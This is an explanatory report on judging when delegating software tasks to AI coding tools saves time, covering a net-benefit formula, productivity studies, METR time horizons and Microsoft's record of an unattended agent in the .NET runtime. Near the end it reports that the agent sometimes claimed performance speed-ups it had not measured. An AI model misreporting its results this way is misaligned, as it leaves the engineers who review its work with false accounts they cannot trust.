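# When AI assistance pays off: how to judge which tasks to hand over

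## What AI coding tools do and what counts as a benefit

AI coding tools are programs that write and change code. They run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code, and they start from either half-written code or an instruction in ordinary language. Programmers use them for anything from finishing a line to building a whole feature, and the results vary widely. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They reported modest time savings on most kinds of work, but some spent significantly longer on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to debug and tidy code they had not written and did not fully understand.

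Anyone deciding whether to hand over a task therefore needs to estimate the net benefit, which is what AI help saves minus the time spent instructing, checking and repairing, the expected loss from errors, and any added upkeep. Some of these burdens arise long after the code is written.

### The path of a software change

Suppose an online shop prints 4 March on its invoices as 03/04, in the American order, and customers in Germany read it as 3 April. After one of them complains, someone on the shop's team opens an issue, an entry in the project's task list that describes the problem and lets colleagues discuss it. A good issue contains a specification, which states what the task requires, including what must not change. Here it might require that German customers see the day before the month and that the dates in the monthly file for the tax accountant stay as they are.

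The shop's codebase is all the source code of its software. The team keeps it in a repository, which also stores past versions. Repositories are often hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The programmer who takes the issue starts by creating a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. She finds the files that produce the invoice, edits them, and runs tests, which are small programs that give the code an input and compare its output with the expected answer. One test might request a German invoice for 4 March and check that it contains 04.03. She then records the edits as a commit, a labelled step that she can later reverse. GitHub recommends putting one complete, isolated change in each commit, so that undoing it does not undo anything else.

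When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase submitted for review. Many projects run automatic checks at this point. A colleague reads the change, asks questions and may request revisions. Some repositories block a change until a reviewer approves it. Once the reviewer is satisfied, the programmer merges the pull request, and the edit becomes part of the main version.

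The German customers may still see the old invoice. They get the new one with the next release, a packaged version of the software with its own number and list of changes. Typing the new date format might take five minutes. The rest of the time goes to finding the right file, learning why the tax accountant matters, and waiting for a colleague to have a free half hour.

### Three generations of tools

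AI coding tools have moved steadily from autocomplete to agents that work beside the programmer, and then to agents that work unattended. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses these three categories.

Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used autocomplete tool built on a language model. It reads the surrounding code and comments and proposes a continuation, which the programmer accepts, edits or ignores. For the invoice, it could supply the formatting code, but only after she had found the right place and begun to type. Chatbots followed when ChatGPT launched that November, and for a while programmers copied code back and forth between the chat window and the editor. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of their three generations because people also use them for many things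 besides code.

Coding agents, which began to spread in early 2025, read and edit files, run commands and carry out programming tasks of several steps by themselves. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to put the day before the month on German invoices. The agent searches the codebase, changes the necessary files, runs the tests and tries again if one fails. When the agent is supervised, the programmer watches it work, approves or rejects its edits, and remains responsible for getting them into the codebase. This supervision has loosened over time. According to Anthropic's records from August 2025, its agent, Claude Code, took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

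Unattended agents can take a task as far as a pull request. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a team can assign to an issue as it would a colleague. The agent works on a remote machine, where it finds and edits the relevant code, runs tests and adds its commits to a draft pull request. It notifies the programmer when it is done, and she can then merge the pull request, ask for revisions or discard it. This is delegation, which means giving a whole task to an agent and judging the result rather than working alongside the tool. The programmer's effort shifts to writing the issue and reviewing the code.

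The line between supervised and unattended use has blurred because products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex support both. Delegation is no longer rare. The dataset *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents produced across 116,211 repositories. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's own usage data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, which is too many to watch as closely as a single agent.

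How much an agent can do depends on the model inside it. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized the measure and updated it in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates.

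The same models do less well on tasks where a person has to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models came close to the required standard, while those from a year earlier had fallen clearly short. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

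### Four things called productivity

Reports that AI has made programmers more productive can refer to at least four quantities, and a tool can raise one without changing the others.

The most direct measure of benefit is time per task, which compares the hours someone spends on the invoice fix with AI and without it. This measure also matters most to a person with one task to do, provided it includes the time spent on review and repairs.

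The number of tasks a person or team completes is a separate measure from time saved, because people also take on new work. Anthropic's staff reported a small drop in the time they spent on most kinds of work and a larger rise in how much they produced. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, including nice-to-have dashboards, would not have been done without it. Such a dashboard adds to the number of completed tasks but saves no time, and it is a gain only if someone looks at it. Counts of commits or pull requests are popular largely because they are easy to collect, but an agent can triple the count of pull requests by splitting the invoice fix into three. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues warn in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* that a rise in such activity may reflect better tools or long hours spent making up for bad planning, and that a manager cannot tell which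 from the count alone.

Software released means the versions that reach customers. A merged change does nothing for the German customers until it is released, and Demirer and colleagues find that code output has grown far faster than the number of releases.

The last of the four is value to users, which here means whether customers stop misreading their invoices. The shop is paying for this, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. Forsgren and colleagues point out that a large amount of code may be poor, that good code may not benefit customers, and that usually too many people work on software for anyone to credit an outcome to one of them. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Demirer and colleagues count ratings and downloads in app marketplaces, which leaves out all the software that companies build for their own use.

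### The common rule and what it bundles

Most advice on what to hand over is that AI helps with simple, low-stakes, self-contained work, and that people should keep the work that needs judgement, care and long-term ownership. Programmers use "long-term ownership" to mean continuing responsibility for understanding, repairing and extending a piece of work, and for answering for its failures.

GitHub gives customers of its unattended agent a version of the rule, suggesting that they start with simpler tasks, such as fixing bugs, improving test coverage, updating documentation or clearing up technical debt (old shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder). It says they may prefer to do other tasks themselves, such as broad changes that require knowledge of several repositories, anything involving security or personal data, urgent production problems, tasks with ambiguous requirements,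 and tasks they hope to learn from. Anthropic's engineers had arrived at similar habits on their own. They delegated work that was easy to verify, well defined, separate from the rest of the project, or boring, as well as work whose quality wasn't important. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

The rule is based on experience, but it is still a habit and a vendor's suggestion, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. The engineers who described it were using models from the summer of 2025, and many of them said even then that the boundary kept changing.

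A more serious problem is that the rule treats several properties of a task as one. These are how long the task is, how clearly it is specified, how easily the result can be checked, how much it depends on the surrounding system, how much harm an undetected error would do, and how much maintenance the result will need. They can vary separately, though they often go together, which is why the rule sounds right. Translating a 40,000-line program into another programming language could take a person months, but if the old version still runs, a computer can check the translation overnight by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Deleting customer accounts that have been idle for two years takes a line or two of code, but a reversed comparison sign would delete the active accounts instead. A sales forecast can be entirely self-contained and still be impossible to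 check until the year is over. A script that somebody wrote for a single afternoon's use may become one that the accounts department runs every month, and then someone has to maintain it.

GitHub's two lists overlap for the same reason. It recommends the agent for bugs and advises caution with production-critical problems, but many bugs are production-critical. AI also isn't always worth using for the simplest work. One Anthropic engineer seldom used Claude for tasks of under ten minutes, and another found that explaining the team's codebase to it took longer than doing the task.

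Even the short, clear invoice fix is safe to hand over only because whoever wrote the issue knew about the tax accountant's file and mentioned it. Without that mention, the same five-minute edit may pass the test for German invoices and still swap the days and months in the tax file. The fix is therefore less self-contained than it seems, because doing and checking it safely takes some knowledge of the system around it.

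### What the different kinds of study can show

Three kinds of study supply most of the evidence for testing the rule. In a randomised trial, researchers assign AI to tasks or people at random. The two groups are then alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. In a recent example, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants received one of two Claude models at random, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one task, and because everyone had AI, it doesn't estimate how much time AI saves over working without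 it.

Employers rarely assign tools at random, so researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a group that did not. If adopters go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 16, while the others go from 8 to 10, the estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 4 pull requests a month. The subtraction removes any constant gap between the groups and any trend they share. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is wrong if, for instance, people take up an agent just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues use a similar method on more than 100,000 developers. They match each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users use AI privately. As a check, they apply the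 same analysis to coding tools that contain no AI.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It shows what a model can do, usually working alone, and allows quick comparison between models. It does not show whether the model saves a person time, because no one in a benchmark has to explain the codebase or deal with the result afterwards. Scores expressed as task length also need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

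## Estimating whether AI help will save time on a task

A programmer with one issue in front of her cannot run a randomised trial on it, and the average from somebody else's trial may not fit her task. She can still estimate the net benefit before she starts, by putting hours on each part of it:

G = H − [S + V + (1 − p)R] − qL − M

G is the gain, and H is the time the task would take her by hand. The square brackets contain the work that AI help creates for her. She spends S hours specifying the task, V hours checking the result, and R hours repairing it if necessary. p is the chance that the result needs no repair, so she multiplies R by 1 − p. A two-hour repair needed one time in four adds half an hour on average.

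The remaining terms cover what happens after she accepts the result. L is the number of hours someone will spend dealing with a fault that slipped past her, and q is how much using AI raises the chance of such a fault. If one change in a hundred lets a serious fault through when she works by hand, and two in a hundred do when she uses AI, q is 0.01. A tool that catches her own mistakes can make q negative, which adds to the gain. M is any added upkeep, such as the extra hours a colleague later spends making sense of the code.

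### Three two-hour tasks

Invented numbers show how the terms work. Each of these tasks takes two hours by hand, and M is zero throughout.

| | Cleanup | Change to familiar code | Payments change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying, S | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Checking, V | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no repair, p | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Repair, R | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gain before undetected errors | about 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.15 |
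| Expected loss, qL | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 400 = 4 |
| Gain, G | about 1.5 | −0.2 | −2.85 |

The cleanup consists of deleting unused code and renaming a few badly named functions. Handing it over saves time mainly because she can describe it in six minutes and has little to check herself, since the project's tests do much of the checking. Even if every result needed the half-hour repair, she would still gain 1.1 hours.

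She wrote much of the familiar code herself and can change it in two hours because she knows which parts are fragile. With the agent, she spends half an hour explaining what it needs to know and another 48 minutes checking for problems caused by anything she left out. Six results in ten still need an hour and a half of repair, which averages 0.9 hours per task and takes more time than either of the other steps. She would break even if p rose to about 0.53. But even flawless results would save her only 0.7 hours, because specifying and checking take 1.3. Experienced developers in a METR trial in early 2025 also lost time with AI on projects they knew well.

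The payments change alters how the shop charges its customers' cards. It is nearly as easy to hand over as the cleanup, and handing it over saves 1.15 hours if nothing goes wrong. But suppose AI help adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of an undetected fault, and that such a fault would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, of refunds, phone calls and corrections to the accounts. She would finish early and notice nothing wrong nearly every time, yet the expected loss from faults would be 4 hours, turning the gain of 1.15 hours into an average loss of 2.85.

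Both q and L are hard to estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) partly avoids this difficulty by using a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved divided by the added chance of a fault. For the payments change it is 1.15 / 0.01 = 115 hours, so she only has to decide whether L for a bad payments fault is more or less than about three working weeks. Estimating q is harder. If L is 400 hours, she breaks even when q is about 0.3%, and nobody can judge a chance that small by intuition. Under the statistical rule used in the paper, she would need about a thousand checked results in a row without a fault to be 95% confident that the fault rate was that low. When faults are rare and L is large, she will usually have to base her decision on L.

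The answer also depends on whose hours she counts. She saves the 1.15 hours, while other people deal with the refunds. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result, and who chooses according to her own gains and losses. They prove that she can gain from delegating while her employer loses, even if she judges the AI's reliability correctly. In their model, a worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, so a slight difference in skill at spotting errors can change which she chooses. This is theory, with parameters chosen for illustration, but it gives an employer a reason to count all of L, including the part that falls on other departments.

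### Fast drafts and slow reviews

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does a similar calculation with real figures, using OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced drafts 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its drafts to a human's work 39% of the time. If an expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. The older GPT-4o drafted 327 times as fast as the experts but won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it this way would have made them slower.

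The estimated speed-up of 1.12 times is probably too low, because a draft can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When other experts regraded GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was that the draft was acceptable but the human's was better. Lijo repeats the calculation assuming that repairs take no time and gets 3.6 times, so the true speed-up lies somewhere between the two. Neither figure accounts for catastrophic mistakes, which the graders found in about 3% of the losing drafts.

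Models have improved since GPT-5, which raises p. But however high p gets, the speed-up can't exceed H / (S + V), because she still has to specify the task and check the result. Even an instant, flawless model would have made the GDPval experts at most 3.7 times as fast, unless they also found a quicker way to review. The limit is 5 times for the cleanup, 2.9 for the payments change and 1.5 for the change to familiar code.

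Asking the tool to try again also takes time, because each attempt needs its own check. If every attempt at the familiar code has the same 0.4 chance of being right, she will check 2.5 results on average, which takes 2 hours. Checking once and repairing what she finds takes 1.7 hours. This comparison slightly overstates the time retrying takes, since feedback from a failed attempt usually improves the next one.

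She can always reduce V by checking less, so time spent is a poor guide by itself. If she accepted the payments change without reading it, she would save half an hour of checking and 0.15 hours of expected repairs. But she would also release the 15% of results that needed repair, and if one in ninety of those contained the 400-hour fault, the expected time lost would cancel the saving.

Lijo tested what happens when a checker trusts a draft too much by having an AI model review AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts. Under the instructions, looking up a figure counted as 3 minutes and letting an error through counted as 10 hours. Nearly a third of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo gave it a rate of 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5%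 of briefs. The skipped lookups saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost an average of 135 minutes.

That experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but Lijo re-analyses an older study of management consultants that offers a parallel. On a task just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had the model and a short guide to prompting took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without AI, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The help saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes.

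### What Anthropic's staff handed over

In Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff, people estimated by feel whether AI would save them time on a task. The company surveyed staff, interviewed 53 of the respondents and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions.

Most of the properties the engineers looked for in a task correspond to a term of the formula. Easy verification means a low V. A well-defined, self-contained task has a low S, because there is little to explain, and probably a higher p. Engineers who sent "throwaway" debugging and research code straight to Claude were choosing tasks with a low L and almost no M. Those who did very short jobs themselves, or jobs that needed a long explanation of the codebase, had noticed that S can exceed H. People mostly kept for themselves the design decisions that depended on taste or on knowledge of the organisation, which are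 hard to specify and check.

Staff also delegated simple tasks in areas they knew little about. One engineer who did not know Git or Linux well left most infrastructure problems to Claude. Unfamiliarity raises H, since she would have to learn the subject first, but it also raises V and q, and the engineers disagreed about whether delegating such tasks was a good idea. Some preferred to use Claude where they could recognise a wrong answer. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea that only someone with experience would reject.

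The formula does not account for how boring a task is. An hour of tedious work counts the same in H as an hour of enjoyable work. On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. A person may reasonably hand over such work even if G is zero.

The staff's list also omits reversibility, which belongs in L. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a general framework for handing tasks to AI and to people, includes it along with duration, cost and ease of checking. Replacing a wrong label on a web page takes two minutes, but no one can recall an email that has gone to every customer.

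In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, even though they used Claude in 59% of it on average. These figures are compatible because most tasks where AI help saves time still need a V well above zero. Some respondents took full delegation to mean not checking the result, while others took it to allow a light check. The 0–20% range was also the lowest of five options, so it includes anyone who could delegate nothing.

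These are people's reports about their own work, at a company that sells the tool. The first question on the form was their name. Some had volunteered in response to a message on an internal channel, which probably attracted those with strong opinions. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

Later figures are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude by then wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. This success rate is close to a measurement of p, although Claude also judged whether the sessions succeeded. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with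 AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives the breakdown: 33% of users said 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and about 4% said the whole job. About half of users therefore put the share at 30% or more, a lower threshold than the "half their work" in the headline. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowledge of context, which suggests that experienced people see more ways for a result to be wrong.

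Someone with no record of her own can take a starting value for p from Epoch AI's survey of workers. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions, and made more extensive revisions to another 27%. Two-thirds is a rough guess and probably too high, because people accept some outputs with faults they don't notice. Epoch AI also found no consistent link between how much people edited and how much time they said they had saved.

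### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The formula compares AI help with doing the task by hand, so it makes sense only if she would otherwise have done the task. Much AI-assisted work doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic's staff said that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, some of which was tedious documentation or exploratory work that wasn't worth doing by hand. That figure is a rough average, because they answered this question too in bands of 20 points. Of their Claude Code tasks, 8.6% were what they called "papercut" fixes, for small annoyances that would normally have stayed at the bottom of the list.

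Suppose a dashboard would take ten hours to build by hand but is worth only three hours of work to the team, so nobody builds it. Then an agent makes it possible with one hour of the programmer's time. The formula gives a gain of nine hours, but the team gains only two, because it would never have spent ten hours on the dashboard. If the dashboard were worth only half an hour, the formula would still give a gain of nine hours, but the team would lose half an hour. Replacing H with the value of the result whenever that value is smaller corrects the error. Then q and M have to cover all the risk and upkeep, because there is no handmade dashboard to compare with.

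METR (2026) uses an example to show how this affects claims about productivity. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she now does four documents and eight pull requests a day. With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two, because she gets some benefit from the extra pull requests but did not want them enough to make them when each took an hour. The gap between the two figures widens as the speed-up grows. If AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new, and under one plausible assumption about what she values, the true gain is 124%.

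An extra task can be worth almost as much as the time it used to take or barely more than the time it takes now. If that time falls from five hours to one, a task worth 4.9 hours gains 3.9 hours, and a task worth 1.1 hours gains 0.1. METR's mathematical note adds up these gains as the area under a demand curve, which shows how many such tasks a person would do at each length of time per task. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and the value it adds is far less than the time AI saves on it.

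People's own estimates fit this account. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People are poor judges of their own speed-up, so the gap between the speed and value estimates is more informative than either number. Some developers in METR's late-2025 experiment (2026) also said that once they had agents, they chose different tasks that suited the AI.

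The value of the extra work is still uncertain. Kwa (2026), of METR, considers the possibility that much of Anthropic's recent growth in code is code nobody would have written before, worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. His examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. But some neglected work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic's gain was avoiding the harm those errors had been causing, rather than saving four years of work, because no one was going to spend that long on it.

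### Time spent waiting for the agent

H, S, V and R are all hours of the programmer's attention, and the formula has no term for the time the agent spends working. Suppose the agent takes 40 minutes over the cleanup. If the programmer just waits, her gain falls from 1.5 hours to about 0.9. If she works on something else, she loses only the few minutes it takes to return to the cleanup. Lijo counts waiting as the worker's own time, which is right for someone who does nothing else in the meantime. Some of the engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study always had several copies of Claude running, and one researcher had many copies explore different approaches to the same problem.

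Running agents in parallel helps only if using an agent already saves her time on each task. A cleanup with an agent takes just under half an hour of her attention, so she could finish about 17 in an eight-hour day, compared with 4 by hand. A change to familiar code takes 2.2 hours of her attention however many agents are running, so she would finish fewer than 4 in a day.

Waiting does matter when someone else needs the result. If the shop cannot take payments, it loses 40 minutes of sales while an agent works on the fix, whatever the programmer does in the meantime. She also has to check the results of every agent she starts. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review became the new bottleneck.

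## Judging the length and clarity of the task

Before the programmer hands over a task, she can estimate S, the time she will need to specify it, and p, the chance that the result will need no repair. Both depend on the task's length and the clarity of its description. A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If the description is vague, she spends time either clarifying it first or repairing the result later.

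### Early trials with complete instructions

The best-known early estimate of how much time Copilot saves comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's launch, the researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the saving was real but its size is very uncertain.

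The task was close to ideal for an AI tool. Its description, about twenty lines long, gave the code to return in each situation and showed the exact layout of a reply. It also let programmers ignore several complications, such as handling real network traffic. Participants started from a nearly empty project, so they had no existing code to break. They could run twelve tests as often as they liked, and they were done when all twelve passed. Small web servers are also a standard exercise, so Copilot's model had probably learned from many of them.

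The researchers had done most of the work that the formula counts as S and V before the timing started, so the 71 minutes exclude the time spent writing that description and those tests. A programmer who starts with a complaint from a German customer has to do that work herself.

In the summer of 2024, Google researchers tested AI on a task meant to be more like their colleagues' ordinary work. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a message-logging service to ten existing files. The engineers had not seen the files before and had to look up Google's own conventions. Half could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapted pasted code to fit the code around it, and one that edited a selected passage on instruction. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the rest. After adjusting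 for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with an interval from roughly 40% faster to 3% slower.

Paradis and colleagues think their result fell so far below Copilot's mainly because they studied Google staff instead of a mixed group of freelancers. But the tools and the task differed too, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that every later study of a broader population has produced a smaller figure than Copilot's.

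Even Google's task came with specific instructions and a set of tests that defined success, and its designers kept it under three hours. Both trials therefore probably overstate how much time the tools of their day saved on ordinary work. The results are also dated, since neither tool could carry out a task by itself.

### How success falls with length

Each trial used a single task, so neither can show how the chance of success changes with length. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times, and fits a curve to the results:

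P = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^k]

P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is always much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These points imply a k of about 0.8, which makes the curve gentle. A task has to be more than five times shorter for GPT-5's failure rate to fall from 50% to 20%. By the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 90% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, but would still complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

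Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to hand over without review. This measurement is weaker than it looks because the curve behind it has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, and the 80% horizon may then shrink even though the model is no worse at short tasks (METR, 2026). Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI is another reason to distrust the curve's exact shape for short tasks.

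Recent horizons are longer and less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and many of the human times for those it had were guesses. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update. If GPT-5's ratio applied to a 40-hour horizon, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours, but this is only a rough guide because the ratio varies from model to model.

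The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

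### From the curve to one particular task

A programmer who knows a codebase well should look up a newcomer's working time on METR's curve, rather than her own. METR timed people who were new to each task, and describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Suppose she can make a change in two hours, but a capable newcomer would need eight. Then eight hours is the better length for estimating p, while H, her own time by hand, is still two. Even if an agent can make the change, it may save her no time, because she could do the work herself in two hours.

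The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a single failure cuts the chance of success on an identical second attempt from 50% to about 17%, because the task is now more likely to be one that the model always fails. She is better off giving the agent new information or doing the task herself than retrying unchanged.

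Clarity is the bigger difficulty. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program scores most of the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Figures from inside the AI companies show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents used in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, these agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They therefore had about an even chance of completing a task a few hours long, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

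Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples mean little, because the companies and METR use different tasks and definitions of success, and METR did not measure the extrapolated values. But a gap this large is reason enough not to estimate p for a vague task from a benchmark of clear ones.

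### How quickly the estimates go out of date

On clear tasks, last year's estimate of p, the probability of success, is already too low. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. Models would then succeed about 87% of the time on a task they now complete half the time, assuming the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded, as Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3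 or 3 times. Its main measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, is 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. A team that keeps its own record of p should update the figures for clear tasks every few months, though its experience with vague tasks may stay accurate for longer.

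### Ten months of an unattended agent in .NET

Microsoft has published a detailed record of delegating real work to an AI agent in a mature codebase, the .NET runtime. The runtime has about 14 million lines of code and runs programs written for the company's .NET platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, its maintainers had GitHub's unattended agent open 878 pull requests. They merged 535 and closed 253 without merging them, and the other 90 were still open when the count ended. Excluding the open ones, 67.9% were merged, compared with 87.1% of pull requests by Microsoft staff and 79.7% of those by outside contributors.

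The rate varied with the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

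The 30-point gap between cleanup and performance is too large to be due to chance. The order in the middle of the table means much less, because chance could produce a five-point gap between bug fixes and features with these numbers.

The agent did well at cleanup because the maintainers could say exactly what they wanted. Performance work includes different kinds of tasks. The agent could write a difficult optimisation when an engineer told it precisely what to do, but it was poor at working out whether a change made the program faster, and it sometimes reported speed-ups it had not measured. The team has since connected it to a system that runs speed tests, which helps more with checking the results than with making the task clear.

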